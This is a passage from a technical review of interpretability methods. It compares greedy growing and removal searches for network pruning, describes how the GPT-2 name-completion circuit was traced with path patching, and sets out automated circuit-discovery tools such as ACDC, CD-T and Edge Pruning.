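None of these studies of image circuits ran a growing search and a removal search on the same network with the same goal. The clearest comparison comes from network compression, where researchers want a smaller network that needs less compute and care less about how it works. Most compression methods in 2020 deleted neurons from a trained network, but Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, started from an empty network and added the trained neurons back one at a time. They proved how fast the error falls for simple networks, and their method beat a matching removal search on ImageNet. However, their search could pick the same neuron more than once, which circuit searches don't normally allow, and much of the theoretical advantage depends on these repeats.

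### The selection rule

The theory covers networks with one layer of N neurons between the input and the output. The network's prediction for an input x is the average of its neurons' outputs:

f(x) = (σ_1(x) + σ_2(x) + … + σ_N(x)) / N

Each σ_i(x) is the neuron's activation multiplied by its output weight b_i. The loss is proportional to the mean squared difference between the predictions and the correct labels on the training data. The search then works as follows:

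1. Start with an empty selection.
2. For each of the N neurons, including any already selected, calculate what the loss would be if one more copy of it joined the average.
3. Add the neuron that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss is low enough.

Picking a neuron repeatedly gives it more weight. If the selection contains neuron P three times and neuron Q once, the small network outputs 0.75P + 0.25Q. After n steps, the network has at most n different neurons, and often fewer. Wolfe, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* that repeated selection is equivalent to changing the neuron's output weight, so one could regard it as a form of training during the search.

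### Why the error shrinks

The first of two results from Ye and colleagues needs only mild conditions, mainly that the data and the activation function stay within fixed limits. After n selections, the loss is at most L* + O(1/n), where L* is the loss of the best weighted average of all N neurons and the O(1/n) term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n. L* is never higher than the original network's loss, because that network is itself an average of its neurons.

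The second result is a faster rate, O(1/n²), for sufficiently over-parameterised networks. Here this means that the neurons are numerous and varied enough that some weighted average of them can fit every training label exactly, even after any change to the labels of size up to γ.

The first rate is easiest to see when an exact fit exists, so that L* is zero. Each neuron's errors on the training examples can be treated as a vector whose squared length is the neuron's mean squared error. After n selections, the small network's error vector is the average of the n selected neurons' vectors.

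Some weighted average of the arrows is zero, so they can't all point the same way as the running sum. At least one must be at right angles to the sum or point partly back against it. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding that arrow raises the squared length of the sum by at most D², where D is the largest distance between the outputs of any two weighted averages of neurons. The greedy rule picks the neuron that leaves the shortest sum, so it does at least as well. After n steps, the squared length of the sum is at most nD², and therefore

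mean squared error ≤ nD² / n² = D² / n

In the over-parameterised case, some arrow always points back against the sum by at least γ. The longer the sum is, the more adding that arrow shortens it, and the sum stops growing beyond a length of D²/(2γ). Since its length is bounded, dividing the sum by n gives a squared error that falls as 1/n². For example, with D = 2 and γ = 0.5, 100 selections guarantee a squared error of at most 0.04 by the first argument and 0.0016 by the second.

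In the general case, where no average fits the labels, Ye and colleagues bound the excess loss at step n by (1 − 1/n) times the previous excess, plus C/n² for a constant C. Adding up these terms gives a bound of order (log n)/n, slightly worse than the 1/n they state. This doesn't affect the faster rate, which has a separate proof.

The argument also explains why this search doesn't get stuck the way greedy growth does on an AND. The neurons' outputs add up, and the loss is a bowl-shaped function of their average. If some mix of neurons would improve the fit, at least one neuron on its own moves the average in a direction that lowers the loss. In a deeper network, a neuron may be useless until another is added in a later layer, so the guarantee no longer applies. Ye and colleagues only conjectured that the faster rate extends to deep networks.

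They also compared their rates with earlier theory on training a small network from scratch, which gives an error of O(1/n) plus a usually small extra term. They conclude that training a large network and selecting from it is provably better than training a small one directly. The rates are upper bounds, so a faster rate for selection doesn't strictly prove that direct training does worse. But in a simulation with 100 training examples and a large network of 1,000 neurons, the errors of both methods followed the predicted rates.

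### Why removal has no such guarantee

At each step, the matching removal search deletes the neuron whose absence gives the lowest loss. The appendix to *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* gives an example where this fails. The example has 43 neurons and two training examples, so each neuron's outputs are a pair of numbers. The correct labels are (0, 1).

| Neuron | Output on first example | Output on second example |
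|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 43 | alternately about 3 and about 1 | 1 |

An exact fit is possible if neurons can be repeated. Ye and colleagues point to four copies of neuron 3 and one of neuron 4, which average to (0, 1). The greedy rule can reach an exact fit in only three picks. Neurons 1 and 3 tie for the first pick. If the search takes neuron 1, it then picks neuron 2 and neuron 1 again, and the average of (0, 1.5), (0, 0) and (0, 1.5) is (0, 1). If the search takes neuron 3 first, three picks still bring the squared error below 0.0002.

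The removal search can use each neuron only once. It deletes neurons with large first outputs until only neurons 1, 2, 3 and 42 remain. Their average is a squared distance of about 0.03 from the labels, and any further deletion makes the fit worse. Since L* is zero here, no guarantee of the form "L* plus an amount that shrinks to zero" can hold for removal.

Those four neurons are the best possible selection without repeats, and greedy growth without repeats finds the same four. So the removal search does worse here because it can't reweight neurons, not because it removes neurons instead of adding them. A typical circuit search either includes a component at its trained strength or leaves it out, so this example gives no reason to prefer growing in that setting.

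Ye and colleagues give a second reason, which does depend on whether the search adds or removes neurons. A removal search chooses from a shrinking set and can't bring back a neuron it deleted by mistake. A growing search chooses from all N neurons at every step, so later picks can dilute a bad early one. But this advantage also depends partly on averaging, because if a growing search adds components at full strength, a bad early choice stays in the circuit unless a later step removes it.

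### Deep networks and ImageNet

For deep networks, Ye and colleagues apply the rule to one layer at a time, from input to output. They empty the first layer and add its filters back, measuring the loss at the network's final output on small random batches of training images. When the loss comes within a chosen distance of the original network's loss, they move on to the next layer. The later layers stay complete while an earlier one regrows, so the search never starts from an entirely empty network. At the end, they fine-tune the smaller network by training its remaining weights for 150 more passes through the data.

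On ImageNet, selecting neurons one at a time reduced ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, from 3.68 billion operations per image to 2.64 billion. Accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.4% for the full model. A smaller version with 2.07 billion operations reached 72.9%. The 0.1-point gain is too small to suggest that selection improves a network, especially since the full model in the comparison didn't get the same extra training.

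They also ran the removal search with the same experimental settings on ResNet-34 and on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones:

| Network | Removal: accuracy | Removal: operations | Growth: accuracy | Growth: operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, larger | 73.1% | 2.81 billion | 73.5% | 2.64 billion |
| ResNet-34, smaller | 72.4% | 2.22 billion | 72.9% | 2.07 billion |
| MobileNetV2, larger | 71.4% | 257 million | 71.9% | 258 million |
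| MobileNetV2, smaller | 70.8% | 215 million | 71.2% | 201 million |

Growth was 0.4 or 0.5 points more accurate in all four comparisons and used fewer operations in three of them. This is reasonable evidence that growth worked better for compression on these two networks, although four comparisons are few and the paper doesn't report run-to-run variation. The results don't isolate the effect of search direction, because only the growing search could select a filter repeatedly. A removal search that could also adjust weights would have been a fairer comparison.

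Two further experiments suggest that the selected weights carry useful information from the large network. Fine-tuning a small MobileNetV2 with 170 million operations gave 70.4% accuracy, while retraining the same structure from random weights gave 69.0%. When Ye and colleagues cut three sizes of MobileNetV2 down to about 96 million operations, accuracy was highest for the network that started largest (66.2%) and lowest for the one that started smallest (64.9%).

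Later in 2020, Ye, Wu and Liu described a search in *Greedy Optimization Provably Wins the Lottery* that starts from an empty layer and, at each step, adds a neuron, removes one or changes a neuron's weight, whichever most reduces the error. One version measures error against the original layer's output, which makes the problem easier to analyse. They proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of neurons kept, and that this holds for deep networks without the over-parameterisation condition. In practice they ran both this version and one that measures error at the final output, and kept whichever worked better for each layer. ResNet-34 again reached 73.5%, now with 2.20 billion operations.

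Compression research has since moved on to language models, where even one pass of greedy selection over billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, criticise greedy methods for ignoring how weights interact. They let each keep-or-delete decision take a value in between, solve that easier problem, and then round the answers. *PW-Pruning* (2026) still starts from an empty set. It applies to speech models built from many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and selects which experts to keep. The method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a substitute score, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the model's accuracy.

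### How much training the large network needs

In theory, the large network may not need training at all. Ye and colleagues show that the O(1/n²) rate also applies to random weights if the network is wide enough and its neurons are varied enough. Wolfe and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with networks of 5,000 to 20,000 neurons. They cut each network down to 200 neurons at regular points during training and found no good subnetworks at the start. The over-parameterisation condition didn't hold at that point either, even in very small experiments.

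They also derived how many training steps are enough for the 1/k guarantee to hold after k selections:

t ≳ −log k / log(1 − cd/m²)

Here m is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values and c is a constant. For large m, the formula grows roughly as m² log k / d, which is much faster than the logarithmic growth in dataset size that Wolfe and colleagues describe. The experiments support the general claim that larger datasets need more training, and on MNIST the requirement did seem to level off. Good subnetworks took about 8,000 steps to appear on MNIST, 60,000 on CIFAR10 (a set of small photographs) and 500,000 on ImageNet, though these datasets also differ in difficulty.

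Full training was often unnecessary. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 subnetworks with 60% of the original operations reached 72.56% accuracy when selected after 100 passes through the data and 72.65% when selected after 150.

### Low loss and the original computation

A compressed network only needs to be small and accurate, but a circuit must also reflect what the original network does. Greedy forward selection falls short of this requirement in several ways.

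The search measures error against the correct labels, so it rewards a subnetwork for fixing the original network's mistakes. The best weighted average can have a lower loss than the full network, which is good for compression but unfaithful to the original network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this by using the model's own decisions as the target when extracting circuits from vision transformers. Ye, Wu and Liu also measure error against the original network's outputs, which brings their method closer to a circuit search. However, selecting a neuron repeatedly still gives it a weight it didn't have in the original network.

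Fine-tuning causes a bigger problem because it can add new computations, as can the retraining that Hamblin and colleagues avoided. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) compared methods of choosing which neurons to remove from the last block of a small vision transformer. After the same fine-tuning, every method, including random selection, ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% accuracy. Accuracy after fine-tuning was therefore almost no evidence of which neurons had mattered. The ImageNet results for greedy selection have the same weakness as evidence about circuits, since they all come from fine-tuned networks.

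Selection can create a function even without fine-tuning. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes subnetworks of untrained networks that perform well without changing any weights. If each subnetwork has a small chance q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which is tiny when S is huge. The full random network doesn't perform the task, so the subnetwork can't explain how the full network would perform it.

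Researchers can check a circuit search for this problem by running it on a network that lacks the behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a test for language models that shuffles some of the weights within each layer, which breaks the model's algorithms but keeps properties such as the average size of the activations. If the search still finds a circuit that performs the task, the circuits it finds in normal models probably also contain spurious parts.

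Asiaee tests more directly whether a reduced network works like the original. He applies the same activation patching to the retained neurons in both networks and checks whether the networks' predictions still agree. Two networks can fail this test even if their predictions match on every ordinary input.

A smaller network isn't necessarily easier to understand, either. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights and looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about each class. These circuits contained an average of 15% of the nodes in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. Fine-tuning without pruning also enlarged them a little, so Zhang argues that such comparisons need a fine-tuned but unpruned control.

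## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2, traced backward from the output

To explain how GPT-2 small completes names, Wang and colleagues built a circuit backward from the model's answer. At each step they worked out what a group of attention heads did, then looked for the earlier heads that influenced it. The compression searches, by contrast, kept any neuron that lowered the loss, whatever it computed. The final GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads and recovers 87% of the model's performance on the task, but it fails the hardest test of completeness.

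The task is indirect object identification, as in the earlier example of choosing "Mary" over "John" as the person who receives the drink. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them.

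### Path patching

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding something to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Activation patching mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests the route from one head (the sender) to one receiver, such as the final logits or an input of a later head:

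1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLP layers respond normally.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

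The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the running sum and the MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the idea into a way to state and test claims about which routes carry a behaviour.

The receiver can be just the query, key or value input of a head, all of which read from the residual stream. The head computes a query at its current position and a key at every position it could attend to, and the match between query and key sets the attention weight. The value is the information the head copies from a position. Researchers can therefore patch the query to test what steers a head's attention, or the value to test what the head passes on.

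### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues first tested the direct route from every head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

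Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so something must direct them to "Mary". In the second round, Wang and colleagues tested routes into the name movers' queries and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads send two signals: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in outputs from sentences with the names or their positions changed. The results roughly fit a sum:

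logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. The variable t is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. When only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The model then ranks "John" higher, even though the name signal is still correct.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the third round tested which heads affect the values that the S-inhibition heads copy from there. Two of the heads it found attend from the second "John" to the first, and two attend to the word after the first "John". The second pair are induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by raising the logit of B after A B … A. Here their useful output seems to be the location of the earlier name, although Wang and colleagues didn't work out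 how the heads encode it.

A fourth round, through the keys of the induction heads, found two heads that copy information about each token to the next position. This lets an induction head recognise the word that followed the first "John". Three more heads with weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction patterns came from testing the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The full circuit is:

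| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repetition by attending to the first occurrence |
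| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by attending to the word after the first occurrence |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about each token to the next position |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the first three rounds of this procedure in a model with more layers and found the same sequence of name movers, inhibition heads, and induction and duplicate token heads.

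The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept intact throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The circuit of 26 heads therefore accounts for how information moves between positions, but it depends on MLPs whose role is still unexplained.

### Why the trace could not stop at the name movers

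To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the first round of path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads now wrote the name to the output. Of the heads that didn't already belong to another class, they added the eight strongest to the circuit. Four of these backup heads closely resemble ordinary name movers, and the other four are more varied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work without some heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

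This is the OR case in a real model. Path patching changes one sender while the other heads work normally, so a backup head has little measurable effect. A single trace can therefore explain the answer on ordinary input but miss heads that would produce it if the main heads were damaged. Finding the backups required ablating the known heads and tracing again, and those backups could have further backups of their own.

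The negative name movers also appeared in the first round, but patching them increased the logit difference because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls one of them, 10.7, a copy-suppression head, a later label from work by McDougall and colleagues.

A trace that follows only helpful heads would leave out the negative heads, and so would a search that stops once the score is high enough. Removing both negative heads from the finished circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

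### How well the circuit passes its tests

For the main faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this figure depends heavily on the test. The circuit specifies connections between heads, but the original test ablated whole heads. Ablating connections at the specified positions instead gave a median score well over 100%. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Even with the original method, scores varied widely between sentences, and the circuit reproduced the model's behavior poorly on many of them despite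 the average score.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness was not enough. Wang and colleagues built a naive 13-head version without the backups, the negative heads or the three weaker detectors. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's.

The completeness test exposed the difference. Wang and colleagues chose the set K of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model in three ways:

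- They drew random sets of heads.
- They removed an entire class, such as all the name movers.
- They built sets greedily, repeatedly drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and removing the one that most increased the mismatch.

With random sets and entire classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit often scored much lower than the model. Both circuits differed more from the model with the greedy sets. For the 26-head circuit, the gaps were as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mix classes, it isn't obvious from them which part is missing. The 26-head circuit is clearly incomplete, and testing only random sets would not have shown this.

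For each head, Wang and colleagues tested minimality by looking for a set K of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 7.9 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed, but a head could pass with a very small effect. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was only 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference. The test also counts changes in either direction, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

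The explanation predicted a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small identifies the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Inserting the same sentence with John's name gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. People could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the role of duplicate detection.

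*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the circuit explains the model's errors. It refines the published circuit by adding candidate heads and then deleting any the circuit does not need.

Much smaller sets of heads can control the answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of selected heads with those from another sentence and checked whether the model gave the other sentence's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in each of five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. This doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit, because the rest of the model still runs normally and the replacement activations already include the effects of earlier heads. But the number of heads needed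 differed even though all six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the details are specific to one trained model.

### Automating the trace with information flow routes

Wang and colleagues had to choose the receivers and positions for each round by hand, based on what they had learned in the previous round. Automated traces follow a fixed rule instead. They score every component that feeds into those already selected, keep the highest-scoring ones and repeat.

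Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace the states of the residual stream at each token position:

1. Start from the final state at the last position.
2. Split the state into the vectors that add up to it: the stream as it was before the layer, plus the outputs of the attention heads or the MLP. Split each head's output further by the position it came from.
3. Score each vector's importance and keep those above a threshold τ.
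4. Move to the earlier states that the kept vectors came from, and repeat until reaching the input.

If y is the state and z is one of the vectors in the sum, then

proximity(z, y) = max(0, |y| − |z − y|)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / total proximity of all the vectors

where |y| is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1). Their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, so their importances are 0.57, 0.43 and 0. The third vector scores zero because it pushes against the total.

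This score measures a vector's share of the whole state, not its effect on "Mary" relative to "John". It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The S-inhibition heads can still enter the graph because they write to the same stream as the name movers, but the graph doesn't show that they work by changing the name movers' queries.

With τ = 0.03, the routes for the name task were mostly made up of the heads found by hand, plus several that appeared in almost every sentence. Those extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on three-name sentences. They don't report a single accuracy score for this overlap. A batch of 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, a removal search that recovers part of the same circuit.

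Information flow routes are faster than patching because they need one ordinary forward pass instead of many patched runs. They also work on sentences that have no natural corrupted version. But *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to study multilingual models, reports that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more generic components.

### Automating it with contextual decomposition

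Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) is closer to Wang and colleagues' procedure because it measures how much one head's output affects another head. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split a source head's output into an irrelevant part γ, which is the head's average output on three-name sentences, and a relevant part β, which is its output on the current sentence minus that average.

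The method carries both parts forward with a set of equations for each type of layer. For a layer that multiplies its input by weights W, for example, the relevant part becomes Wβ plus a share of the layer's constant term. At each later point, the two parts still add up to the model's actual activation. The search then runs as follows:

1. Take the model's output as the target.
2. For every earlier head, carry its two parts forward to the target and calculate its relevance.
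3. Add the most relevant heads to the circuit, for example the top 5%.
4. Delete heads whose removal improves the circuit's score.
5. Make the newly selected heads the targets and repeat, until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

When the target is the output, relevance is the logit difference calculated from β. When the targets are heads, it is

R(s, T) = sum over targets t of |β_t| / |γ_t|

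If the absolute values of the entries at a target sum to 2 for the relevant part and 8 for the irrelevant part, the source's relevance to that target is 2/8, or 0.25. This ratio ignores the direction of the effect, which helps the method find negative name movers. However, the deletion rule in step 4 can then remove them, because the circuit has a higher logit difference without them.

Each earlier head needs its own decomposition, which takes about as much compute as one forward pass. Hsu and colleagues report runtimes of seconds, while ACDC often took hours in their experiments. Those hours are far longer than Ferrando and Voita's eight minutes, so the speed-up depends a lot on the setup.

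To measure agreement with hand-found circuits, Hsu and colleagues used ROC AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random head from the reference circuit above a random head outside it. CD-T averaged 97% on name completion and two other tasks, where 50% would be chance. They also followed Wang and colleagues' trace round by round, choosing the positions by hand:

| Traced from | Heads from the hand-found circuit | Main differences |
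|---|---|---|
| Output | All name movers and negative name movers; backups 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 | Found only three of the eight backups |
| Name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | Missed 8.6 and gave some other heads high scores |
| S-inhibition heads | 3.0, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | Found 5.10 instead of 6.9 |
| Induction heads | 3.0, 4.11 | 3.0 mostly drowned out the other duplicate token heads; 2.2 was one of several contenders |

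CD-T reached the full model's score with fewer heads than edge attribution patching needed. But the hand-found circuits performed better than CD-T circuits of the same size, which suggests that some of the disagreements are errors by CD-T. Others may be heads that the hand-found circuits missed. Miller and colleagues warn that agreement with a reference circuit can mislead if the reference came from a different kind of ablation. The circuit is also too well known to be a reliable test of AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists many of the heads and their roles from memory.

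### Tracing the type of connection

CD-T and information flow routes find heads but don't show whether they act through queries, keys or values. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) address this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with UNPACK, which divides a head's credit for the answer among those three inputs and passes that credit back to the components that produced them. Like information flow routes, UNPACK needs only one forward pass, and it can restart from any head.

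On 100 name-completion prompts, UNPACK recovered the three connections that Wang and colleagues had described: from S-inhibition heads to name-mover queries, from duplicate token and induction heads to S-inhibition values, and from previous token heads to induction keys. The expected class of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better. S-inhibition heads ranked first among contributors to the name movers' queries but only tenth among contributors to their keys. However, these rankings exclude the first layer, which contains two of the three duplicate token heads.

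UNPACK gives first-layer components high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. But the heads found by hand in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated. A large contribution therefore isn't enough to show that a component matters for the task, and telling which components do again requires three-name sentences. Some tasks have no such matched prompts, including one in which the model must fill in a later year.

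## Removing parts from the full language model until only the circuit is left

A removal search deletes connections, or edges, from the full model, whereas a backward trace adds heads. The best-known removal search for language models is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC tests one edge at a time. Later methods adjust all edges together and usually find smaller or more faithful circuits, but they may find a subnetwork that does the task differently from the full model.

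### ACDC step by step

The user supplies prompts that bring out a behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. The search then works as follows:

1. Take the full graph as the current circuit, H.
2. Visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, pick one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
4. If this barely changes the model's output distribution, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
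5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

With G as the full model, the rule in step 4 is to delete an edge if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two output distributions. Suppose H already differs from G by 0.100 and τ is 0.01. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.104, ACDC deletes it. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.130, that edge stays.

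The rule compares each new circuit with the previous one, so small losses can add up. A hundred deletions with a loss of 0.005 each would produce a total loss of 0.5, although each was well below the threshold.

Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so ACDC deletes its incoming edges too. But ACDC makes only one pass, so it can keep an edge that a later deletion makes unnecessary. Repeated passes avoid this, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that they end with a circuit from which no single component can be removed.

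### Comparison with circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is valid. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it.

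They also varied τ and calculated the ROC AUC for recovering the hand-found edges, where 0.5 is again chance. The score depended heavily on how they measured the behaviour and what they put in place of deleted edges:

| Task | KL, corrupted values | Task's own measure, corrupted values | KL, zeros | Task's own measure, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
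| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Name completion | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

ACDC found the 68-edge circuit using the task's own measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. Over the whole range of thresholds, that setting did slightly worse than chance (0.46). ACDC can therefore find an excellent circuit at one threshold and still be unreliable when nobody knows the right circuit in advance.

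KL divergence was the best measure overall, but no replacement value was best in every case. Conmy and colleagues also ran tests on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, because a tool called Tracr had compiled the models from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 with corrupted values.

In the documentation task, a small model with a graph of 1,377 edges has to choose the next variable name in a description of a Python function. Raising the threshold τ from 0.005 to 0.095 reduced the number of edges ACDC kept from 258 to 34. Agreement with a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. The 34-edge circuit closely resembled the 37-edge one found by hand, but on average both gave a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, with logit differences of −1.7 and −1.6, compared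 with 0.48 for the full model.

The order in which components are tested can matter too. On a task about repeated sequences, ACDC did better when it tested the heads within each layer in increasing numerical order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so there is no reason to expect this order to work best elsewhere.

### Components that ACDC misses

In one run on name completion, ACDC kept nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads, which were enough to do the task, but no negative name movers. Negative heads lower the logit difference, so ACDC never kept one at any threshold when it was set to maximise that difference. With KL divergence and a much lower threshold, ACDC kept negative heads, but the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't identified by hand.

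In the OR case, ACDC keeps only the head it tests last, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a small transformer. In GPT-2 small, it can delete a backup name mover with little effect as long as the main name movers remain. Lowering the threshold doesn't reliably prevent this, since removing a true backup has no effect.

### Learning a mask over every edge

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, replaces the sequence of deletions with one optimisation problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and every edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1. If y_j is component j's current output and y_j′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, component i receives

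sum over earlier components j of [z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × y_j′]

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. If the clean value is 5, the corrupted value is 1 and the mask is 0.75, the edge carries 4. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to

minimise the average KL(full model, circuit), with at least a share c of the edges removed

To enforce the second part, the method adds a penalty, λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The method adjusts the two λ values so that the penalty gets stronger when s is below t.

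Mask values between 0 and 1 are useful for training, but a circuit has to either include an edge or leave it out. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask from a random distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and training shifts that distribution. After 3,000 steps on GPT-2 small, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so it has to store all of those outputs separately instead of keeping one shared running sum.

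Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of name completion with 30 sentence templates, using separate prompts for the search and the test. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. The third method was edge attribution patching:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | – |
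| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely rose because it used the same number of training steps in every run. ACDC needed 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to reach the same faithfulness on this task. On simpler tasks, including a version of name completion with only one template, the methods performed much more similarly, except in very small circuits. Edge Pruning also recovered the two Tracr circuits perfectly.

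### Two prompting styles in a 13-billion-parameter model

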